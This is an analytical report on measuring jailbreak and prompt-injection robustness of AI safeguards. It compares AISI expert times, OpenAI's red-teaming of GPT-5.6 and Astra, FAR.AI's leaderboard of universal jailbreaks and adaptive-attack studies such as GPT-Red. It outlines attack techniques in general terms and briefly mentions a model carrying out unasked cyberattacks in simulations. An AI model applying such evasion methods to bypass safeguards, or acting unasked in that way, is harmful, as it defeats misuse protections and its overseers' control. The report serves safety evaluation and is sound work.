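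OpenAI also hired four private red-team organisations, which tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. They saw the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels too. To count as universal, a jailbreak first had to produce prohibited answers to several test requests, and OpenAI then tried it on longer cyber benchmarks. OpenAI says it fixed everything the teams found before launch, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how many hours they worked.

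### Automated search

OpenAI's 700,000 hours of automated search on GPT-5.6 measure computing work rather than elapsed time, with each hour equal to what one A100, an older Nvidia chip, can do in an hour. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do that much work, but 10,000 of them could do it in three days.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added further safeguards, it solved none with the same jailbreak.

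The fall from 10% to zero applies only to that attack. Meanwhile, AISI's experts were finding universal jailbreaks within hours. This suggests that an automated search using a very large amount of computing can miss weaknesses that a few specialists find quickly, so the size of the search is weak evidence of robustness. It doesn't prove that people are better than programs at finding jailbreaks, because the experts had inside information and used their own methods.

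### GPT-6 Astra

The published results for GPT-6 Astra look better. Four private organisations tested it before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also retried previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and none led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques itself, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it added safeguards against them.

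Some of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 may come from how they were tested. For Astra, OpenAI checked whether a jailbreak got the model to do prohibited things, then measured how well the jailbroken model still performed, using ExploitBench for cyber. Some attacks that passed the first check on GPT-5.6 might not have qualified under Astra's test. The private teams also got feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the monitor's reasoning this time. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours human testers spent on either model.

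On the other hand, Astra is better than Sol at developing exploits. With equally strong safeguards, a jailbroken Astra should produce qualifying exploits more often than a jailbroken Sol, so it is somewhat more impressive that the private teams' tests of Astra produced none.

OpenAI's tests of the model without its surrounding safeguards support the same conclusion. OpenAI says it mainly improved those safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra. On a fixed set of attacks, Sol refused 59% of the cyber requests and Astra refused 91.5%. For high-risk biology requests, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%.

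OpenAI built that set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so the set favours Astra. The biology gap resembles AISI's 10-minute result, in which an existing attack broke the first system. OpenAI tried to make the test fairer by taking half the attacks from a program it hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better against attackers that change their approach during a conversation. The improvement is probably real, but refusal rates can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

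OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated search on Astra, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6. This does not show that OpenAI searched less hard, because the Astra figure counts only the computing used by Astra itself, not by the programs that attacked it, and OpenAI says its attackers now get more out of the same amount of computing.

OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra describes no round by AISI. AISI's September 2026 post about Astra covers cyberattacks that the model carried out unasked in simulations, not jailbreaks. No post title on AISI's blog from January to late October 2026 announces a new comparison in expert hours.

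### Which results can be compared

The table puts the tests side by side. "Found" means that the search ended with a universal jailbreak.

| Test | Subject | Inside information | What ended the search | Effort | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier unnamed system | Biology | Not given | Found (public weakness) | 10 minutes | Later unnamed system |
| AISI, later unnamed system | Biology | Not given | Found (new attack) | Over 7 hours | Earlier unnamed system |
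| AISI, recent models from two companies | Biology | Not given | Found in both | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours | Each other |
| AISI, one model on two subjects | Biology; other requests | Not given | Found for both | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes | Each other |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Unclear | Found | 6 hours | GPT-5.6 by AISI, loosely |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, live labels | Found in every round | "Often" within hours | GPT-5.5 by AISI, loosely |
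| Four private teams, GPT-5.6 | Cyber and biology | Monitor's reasoning, live labels | End of test period | Over a month; hours not given | Private teams on Astra, loosely |
| Four private teams, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber and possibly biology | Feedback on blocking | End of test period; none qualified | Not given | Private teams on GPT-5.6, loosely |
| OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 | Mainly cyber | Not given | Not given | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | None |
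| OpenAI's automated search, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber and biology | Often the model's reasoning and safeguard policies | Not given | 200,000 GPU-hours, partial count | None |

Only the first pair compares expert time at two dates. The second and third compare systems or subjects at roughly one date, so they show how robustness varies between them, not whether it has improved over time. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had the same team and subject, and would be the natural start of a cyber series if AISI published exact hours for each round and described its testers' access.

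### What the hours depend on

The same safeguard can take ten hours to break in one test and two in another, most obviously because testers differ in skill. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its expert did to develop a similar attack on the later system. That is reassuring about novices, but it also means a laboratory could make its times fall just by hiring a better tester.

Reports should also make clear whether they give elapsed time or total labour. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours of labour if one expert worked on it for six hours, but 18 if three experts each did.

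Developers have also given testers more inside information. OpenAI called its private testers' access to GPT-5.6 "unprecedented". Greater access can make jailbreaks easier to find, which can hide improvements in the safeguards. To avoid this, a team could run part of each test with only the access an ordinary customer has.

Automated tools also change what an hour of expert work measures. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who starts such a program in the evening and reads the results in the morning may record 30 minutes of work. Unless testers reported the computing used alongside human time, a switch to automated tools would make the safeguards look much weaker than before.

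Repeated testing can make jailbreaks both easier and harder to find. OpenAI says its outside testers have learned how its safeguards work over several launches, which should make them faster. But they also report what they find, and OpenAI fixes it, so they have to keep finding new attacks. AISI also helps developers repair the systems it attacks, so an increase in the time it needs to find a jailbreak may partly reflect its own earlier help.

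The last thing that matters is when a team gives up. Suppose three experts attack the same system separately. One succeeds after six hours, one succeeds after ten, and the third stops after 40 hours with nothing. The average of the two successful searches is eight hours, but that ignores the longest search. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the better estimate of the average time is

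$$\hat{m} = \frac{\text{total hours worked}}{\text{number of jailbreaks found}} = \frac{6+10+40}{2} = 28 \text{ hours}$$

Published expert times could be misleading in this way if teams report only the searches that succeed. Developers may instead tend to publicise long searches that failed, as Anthropic did with the thousands of hours testers spent on Claude Fable 5.

A single successful search also gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed. Under the same assumption, one jailbreak found after seven hours is compatible with an average of between about two and 275 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten successful searches by experts who didn't share ideas would narrow the range to between 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimated average. At seven hours each, those searches would take 70 hours, less than half of the roughly 160 that one full-time tester would have under the EU Code's 20-day guideline.

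## What does one common test of several developers show?

AISI's expert times suggest that some companies' biology safeguards take about ten times as long to break as others', but AISI doesn't name the companies. A July 2026 comparison from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, does name them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is good evidence that developers differ widely, but it can't show whether the best are improving.

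### The attacks and the requests

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance by placing it in a fictional setting. The other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack, for example by encoding its text or adding a scripted follow-up message.

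The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. All 1,500 are static attacks. The researchers left out methods that revise an attack after each refusal, which can beat stronger safeguards but cost too much to run at this scale.

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, split equally between two sets. The DeepHarm set had detailed technical requests with little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. Subject experts rated these requests and suggested corrections. The Propensity set had requests that were less technical and had an obvious harmful purpose.

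The experts agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests, because the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses. But the models rarely answered any of the 360 requests without a jailbreak. In ten tries at each request, Fable 5 answered none, Sol and Gemini one each, and Grok 15. The set therefore seems to avoid the problem of harmless requests that Chouldechova and colleagues found in an older set.

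To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in three stages. They first tried each one on eight requests per domain and kept it for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least four. The remaining combinations then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests. Finally, they ran those that passed on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%. This procedure should miss few universal jailbreaks, since one that succeeds on 75% of requests would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

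### How often the graders were wrong

Three automatic graders, all using GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1. One judged whether the answer complied with the request, and another judged whether it was relevant. The third estimated what share of a list of expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on details.

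Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the graders by labelling 600 answers. Where their labels differed from the graders' verdicts, reviewers labelled the answer again without seeing the earlier verdicts. After this review, the graders' verdicts matched the human labels on 89% of answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. Both error rates may be slightly too low, because the reviewers didn't recheck answers on which the graders and the first labeller agreed.

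The missed successes matter more here because of the 75% threshold for counting a jailbreak as universal. In biology, the graders missed a third of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average and would usually not count as universal. The graders must have missed a smaller share for the strongest jailbreaks, since ten passed the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3, an older model. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of real successes.

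Timm and colleagues say that grading errors don't affect comparisons between models. They could measure the share of successes that graders missed only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), and these two rates are close. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people read 200 randomly chosen answers and found no real successes, so the share missed couldn't be calculated. But those answers suggest that attacks on these two models succeeded less than about 2% of the time on average, so grading errors are unlikely to have hidden hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

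### Results for the four developers

The table counts a jailbreak once even if it was universal in several domains. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that also works when the count is zero.

| Model | Random finds in 1,000 | Rate and interval | Expert-guided finds in 500 | Published cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% (5.0–8.0%) | 385 | About $58 |
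| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% (0–0.4%) | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% (0–0.4%) | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Chance can't explain these gaps, because the highest plausible rate for Fable 5 and Sol is less than half the lowest plausible rate for Gemini. The comparison also slightly favoured attacks on Fable 5 and Sol. In the first stage, the researchers ran those two models at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high level, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

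The red-teamer's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Ranking the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains by how often random attacks succeeded gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often the red-teamer's attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that a random search can locate a developer's weak domains with little effort, although its success rate greatly understates how easily an expert could exploit them.

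Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, perhaps partly because all four developers block most biology requests before the model starts to answer. Without a jailbreak, each system blocked at least 80% of biology requests at that stage. For cyber requests, Fable 5's system blocked all of them and Sol's blocked 81% of the DeepHarm set and 94% of the Propensity set, while Grok's and Gemini's blocked none. Early blocking isn't the only effective safeguard, however. Sol's system blocked fewer than 3% of chemical requests this way, yet neither search found a universal chemical jailbreak on it.

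Fable 5's system blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains when FAR.AI tested it after its suspension, with Anthropic's stricter new cyber classifier in place. The test included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another common test of safeguards, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports wrong refusals alongside the risk score. A similar check on FAR.AI's leaderboard would show how much of the gap between developers comes from better detection and how much from stricter settings.

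FAR.AI's publicity slightly overstates its results. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once". But Sol answered one cyber request without any jailbreak, unless the graders were mistaken. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack on Grok that worked across every domain cost only $58 to develop, but neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

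### How FAR.AI calculated the costs

FAR.AI used two methods to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each figure by that number gives a total search cost of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The $14,200 figure comes from a separate cost model in an appendix, so the often-quoted gap of more than a hundredfold compares two different measures.

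The model describes an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on about a hundred to confirm that they are universal. The attacker stops at the first one confirmed. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103-8)\right] \times \frac{n}{W} \times D$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, and $s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen. The bracket gives the expected number of attempts per combination. There are $n$ combinations, and $W$ is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so $n/W$ is roughly how many combinations the attacker must try. $D$ raises the cost when the successful combinations share many techniques, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

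Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, $W$ is 40 out of 1,000, and $D$ is 1.5. The attacker needs 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 25 combinations. With the adjustment for duplicates, the cost is about $66.

The model gives the following estimates for the two weaker models.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
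| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Timm and colleagues varied the model's settings and found that Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini. But the ranking of domains can depend on the method. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok's weakest domain by simple average, at $24 per find, while in the model it is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, which the simple average counts in full.

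When a search finds nothing, $W$ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers therefore replace $W$ with about 3, using the same reasoning as for the upper limit for bug bounties with no finds. They intend the result as a 95% lower bound on the cost.

The published bound is hard to reproduce from the formula. Grok's entire random search cost about $3,700 and included 40,000 first-stage attempts, or at most 9 cents per attempt. At that price, with no finds to adjust for duplicates, the formula gives a bound for Grok's biology safeguards of about $240 if no combination passed the screen and about $3,100 if every combination did. The published figure is $14,200. The same figure appears for every model and domain without a find, although prices differ between models, so the researchers may have applied one common cap.

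The hundredfold difference in cost is therefore uncertain, though the ranking is not. By the counts alone, a random combination was at least 16 times as likely to be universal on Grok as on Fable 5 or Sol, and nearly five times as likely on Gemini. For the expert's combinations, the figures are about 100 times for Grok and 60 times for Gemini.

Even if the $14,200 bound were correct, it would apply only to someone searching at random among these 67 techniques with FAR.AI's software. AISI's experts, who had inside information, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards before launch. At $300 an hour, $14,200 would pay for about 47 hours of a specialist's work.

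Dollar costs are also a poor measure of change over time. If a developer halved the price of using its model, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would also halve, even if the safeguards stayed the same. Price changes don't affect the success rate of a fixed set of attacks.

### Old and new releases

Timm and colleagues also tested the previous models from three of the developers, which allows comparisons between releases under nearly the same conditions. With expert guidance, they found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. They also found more on Grok 4.5 overall when they used random search.

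The drop in biology from ten jailbreaks to zero is unlikely to be chance if the ten were independent, but they may have shared one technique that SpaceXAI blocked. The threshold can also exaggerate small changes, since a jailbreak whose success rate fell from 76% to 70% would drop out of the count but remain nearly as useful to an attacker. The results suggest that SpaceXAI improved its biology safeguards by an unknown amount, but not its safeguards in general. An average across the five domains would have hidden the difference between biology and the others.

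Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks in either search, and neither did their successors, Fable 5 and Sol. These results don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards became stronger, became weaker or stayed the same. Suppose 0.2% of random combinations would work on the older model and 0.02% on the newer one, a tenfold improvement. The chance of finding none in 1,000 tries is about 14% for the older model and 82% for the newer one, so there is about an 11% chance that neither model's search would find a jailbreak. If the rates were reversed, making the newer model ten times easier to break, that chance would be the same.

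Safeguards on a leading model can get worse. OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its system card for GPT-6.2, a later release, and said it had adjusted the models' refusals in response, according to thezvi's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks would not have changed if the old and new versions both withstood all 1,500 of its attacks.

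Once the number of universal jailbreaks found in a model reaches zero, testers need a more sensitive measure. Timm and colleagues also calculated the average success rate across all attacks, which can keep changing after that point. A fall from 2% to 1% would be real progress that the number of universal jailbreaks wouldn't capture. The other option is to run stronger attacks, including adaptive ones, on both the old and the new model.

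### The Minimal Standard and Google's reply

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that some already use, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and filtering inputs and outputs separately. Timm and colleagues consider failure proof that a model's safeguards are not state of the art, but they stress that passing doesn't make the model secure.

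*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. The standard would give officials a more concrete test than the EU Code's "sufficiently robust". But FAR.AI intends to revise it as attacks and defences change, so it would need to keep running the old version alongside the new one to track a trend across revisions.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since the graders checked whether answers were relevant and detailed, but not whether they were correct or would help someone cause harm. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and cite newer research that found jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues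 had found that jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, so the effect may depend on the model and the attack.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system reflects a view similar to Shah's. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives the most weight to what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing models or tools scores zero for gain. By that standard, a cyber jailbreak on Gemini could get a low score because Grok gave the same help more cheaply. That may be a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a regulator could not use the score to judge how strong Gemini's safeguards are.

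Shah's objection also doesn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than Fable 5 and Sol, since they all faced the same requests, attacks and graders. Differences in severity could make Gemini's 249 jailbreaks less alarming, but Google would need to show that the answers were wrong or of little use. The gap matters for judging misuse rules partly because California's law has applied to all four companies since January 2026.

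### Other common tests

FAR.AI's results are for models from July 2026, and all four companies have since released newer ones. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with more recent scores. The tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks each cover 54 models and use single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

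Gray Swan reports a single-attempt jailbreak rate of 5.7% for chemical requests and 6.2% for biological requests on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical requests. These rates are low but above zero, so the benchmark can still detect improvement or decline in the newest models. They aren't comparable to FAR.AI's 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is the share of attack combinations that worked on most requests in at least one domain.

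iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's chemical and biological safeguard results got worse under sustained pressure. A table of each model's results after one attempt and after many would show whether some developers' safeguards weaken faster than others'.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, instead had human testers pose as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests in two scenarios are too few to rank the companies. But if Brinsa's account is accurate, people got some dangerous help from all four developers' chatbots, including those of the two developers in whose models FAR.AI tried and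 failed to find a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek had therefore not blocked even a publicly known attack on its previous model, though one attack can't show whether the newer model resists others better.

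## How can a trend be read when attack methods improve?

FAR.AI ran the same fixed attacks on every model and left out attackers who adapt, so the differences it found come from the models, not the testers. Timm and colleagues plan to revise those attacks from time to time. After a revision, a new model's score could differ from an old one's because the safeguards changed, the attacks changed, or both.

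In any long series of jailbreak tests, if testers keep the old attacks, developers learn to block them, and new models look safer than they are. If testers switch to better attacks, a model with stronger safeguards can score worse than its predecessor. To separate changes in attacks from changes in safeguards, testers have to run at least one set of attacks on both models. Few published studies do this for complete commercial systems with attackers who adapt.

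### A worked example

Suppose a tester attacks a developer's newest model each year with the best jailbreaks available at the time. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which the attacks succeed. All four numbers are hypothetical.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacks | 60% | 10% |
| This year's attacks | 95% | 40% |

The tester published 60% last year and 40% this year, so readers see only a fall of 20 points. Nobody ran the tests that would have produced the 10% and 95% figures.

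Write $r_{am}$ for the success rate of attack set $a$ on model $m$, with 0 for last year and 1 for this year. The published change can then be split in two ways:

$$r_{11}-r_{00} = \underbrace{(r_{01}-r_{00})}_{\text{safeguards: }-50} + \underbrace{(r_{11}-r_{01})}_{\text{attacks: }+30}$$

$$r_{11}-r_{00} = \underbrace{(r_{11}-r_{10})}_{\text{safeguards: }-55} + \underbrace{(r_{10}-r_{00})}_{\text{attacks: }+35}$$

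Both are correct. They differ because the size of the safeguards' improvement depends on which attacks are used to measure it. Either way, the safeguards improved by more than twice as much as the published series suggests.

Without the unpublished tests, the fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 40% could have very different explanations. If this year's attacks would have succeeded on 60% of requests against the old model, the attacks did not improve and the safeguards account for the whole 20 points. If they would have succeeded on only 40%, the safeguards did not improve, and the tester had a weaker team this year.

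Whether the new safeguards helped more against this year's attacks or last year's also depends on the scale. They lowered the success rate slightly more for this year's attacks (55 points) than for last year's (50 points), but they cut successes only 2.4-fold for this year's attacks, compared with sixfold for last year's. Testers should therefore publish all four success rates instead of a single figure for progress.

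Each missing result has a different bias. The developer has probably blocked many of last year's attacks one by one, so the sixfold cut overstates how well the new model would resist unfamiliar attacks. The testers probably developed this year's attacks partly on the new model, so some may work poorly on the old one, and the 2.4-fold cut may understate the improvement. The improvement against fresh attacks could plausibly lie between the two figures, but it may not.

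The published fall from 60% to 40% is still useful because it compares what an up-to-date attacker could do in each year, which is closer to the public's actual exposure. But a misuse rule applies to developers, not to the people who invent jailbreaks. If attacks and safeguards had improved equally, the series would be flat, and a reader might conclude that a rule had failed even though it had made developers work much harder.

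### Static and adaptive tests

The best evidence on how much testing with fixed attacks can miss is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they picked the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work and kept revising it in response to the results. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They checked the successes by hand, so grading errors don't explain the result.

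Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time. Most of the others were meant to stop prompt injection. The team usually tested each defence separately, whereas a large developer combines several layers with account bans. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to commercial systems. However, AISI's experts have also broken every commercial system they tested, although it took more work.

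Other studies have found gaps of very different sizes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a range of defences on two kinds of AI agent that carry out tasks on the web. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the results for several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The table, which covers only prompt injection, shows that average alongside results for two of the web defences (SnapGuard and DeAction) on one of the agents and results from Nasr and colleagues.

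| Defence | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Average of defences on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Since the gap ranges from under 4 points to about 94, nobody can correct an old static score by adding a standard amount. Static tests can also rank defences wrongly. On the agent in the table, SnapGuard did far better than DeAction against fixed attacks but slightly worse against adaptive ones, though it stayed ahead on the other agent. A developer that replaced a safeguard like DeAction with one like SnapGuard could therefore report a large improvement while leaving its users slightly less protected against adaptive attacks.

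*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It also cites an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues broke each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time. If the paper's claim holds for misuse classifiers, a modest gain in a static score between two releases is almost no evidence of stronger safeguards.

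Testers also mean different things by "adaptive". Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences that the Qwen3-4B study also tested. Their attacks succeeded 71% to 96% of the time, while the Qwen3-4B study's adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time. The two teams used different models and attackers, so the gap has several possible causes, but switching from one team's adaptive test to the other's partway through a series could by itself move the results by tens of percentage points.

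Some defences have held. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attack success stayed low under an automated attacker that learned from its failures, but it tested only one such attacker. Data Sentinel's developers had also reported near-perfect results for their defence against some adaptive attacks, and Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it in every case. A defence may therefore hold in a test only because the attacker was not good enough.

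*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more convincing exception. Its automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets and eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. But a separate program that checked answers before the user saw them let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This success probably doesn't carry over to misuse safeguards, because a program can check for a known secret fairly easily, while dangerous biology advice can take countless forms.

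These gaps don't measure how much attacks have improved over time. Nasr and colleagues stress that they used existing kinds of attack and applied them more carefully. Their attacks might have worked just as well on the day each defence came out. If a tester used static attacks one year and adaptive ones the next, robustness would seem to collapse even if neither attackers nor developers had learned anything new.

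### Evidence that attacks are improving

Davies's experience at AISI is more direct evidence of change over time. He says in his talk that, over two years, his team devised more sophisticated attacks whenever developers made progress. He expects attacks to become more complex in subjects where determined people keep trying. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests therefore probably understates the improvement in safeguards, since the team had learned more by the later test. But he gives no figure for how much better his team became.

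Automated attackers have also become stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. The defending models also learned during training, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new attacks to earn its reward. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that were not in its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

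Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite. On a selected group of defences, people in their online contest collectively succeeded in every case, while their automated search succeeded in 69%. The two studies don't establish that programs overtook people in between, because the targets were different and a contest with more than 500 participants gives people many chances to find a working attack. In 2026, AISI's experts were also still breaking GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours.

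OpenAI ran GPT-Red on several releases, which provides some of the results missing from most series. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This corresponds to testing this year's attack on the old model in the worked example. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release.

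These are real comparisons with one attacker, but OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, but only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections worked on Sol. Some of that drop must come from training against this particular attacker. Once a developer trains on an attacker's output, the attacker begins to share the weakness of a fixed set of old attacks, even though it still adapts to its target.

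Astra's progress looks several times larger against GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI builds and trains against, than against attacks from an outside company. According to OpenAI, resistance to GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, which arrive through material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the lower score is Sol's, as it appears to be, failures fell about 18-fold. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, or about threefold. The two tests count successes differently, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap.

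### Methods, computing power and inside access

Attacks can succeed more often because attackers have better methods, more computing power or more knowledge of the target. The cause matters for a misuse rule because a good method is easy to copy once published, but few criminals own a large computing cluster, and fewer still can watch how a developer's classifiers respond.

Nasr and colleagues tested how much inside knowledge helps an attacker against one defence, MELON. Their automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design, so most of the success did not depend on inside knowledge. Such knowledge may help less against other defences, because MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. In other tests, however, the team fed detectors' confidence scores back to its attacker, which an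 ordinary customer would not have.

The study can't show how much computing power contributed, because the researchers deliberately set no limit on it. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, regardless of how much computing power it took.

GPT-Red shows how hard it is even to define the contribution of computing power. In ten scenarios involving a coding agent, it succeeded more often and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack, so it is the better method by that measure. But OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. The computing power an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on whether they already have the trained model or must build one.

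FAR.AI's results isolate human skill better. On Grok 4.5, its red-teamer's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random combinations drawn from the same set of techniques. Timm and colleagues found that the red-teamer concentrated on a few effective techniques, while the random search wasted attempts on some that made no difference or made an attack worse. Skill therefore made a large difference without new techniques or inside access. How much it helps against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unknown, since neither the red-teamer nor the random search broke them.

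These results suggest that skilful use of known methods explains much of the gap between weak and strong attacks, and that inside knowledge adds less. They don't show what percentage of the gap each factor explains, because no study here varied all three factors on one target. A tester could do so with eight tests per system, one for each combination of method (old or new), inside access (with or without) and computing budget (small or large).

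### Keeping old systems for retesting

Developers could supply the missing numbers most directly by keeping last year's systems and letting testers attack them with this year's methods. The price of testing an older model with static attacks would not deter a regulator, since FAR.AI's random search cost only a few thousand dollars each for Grok and Gemini.

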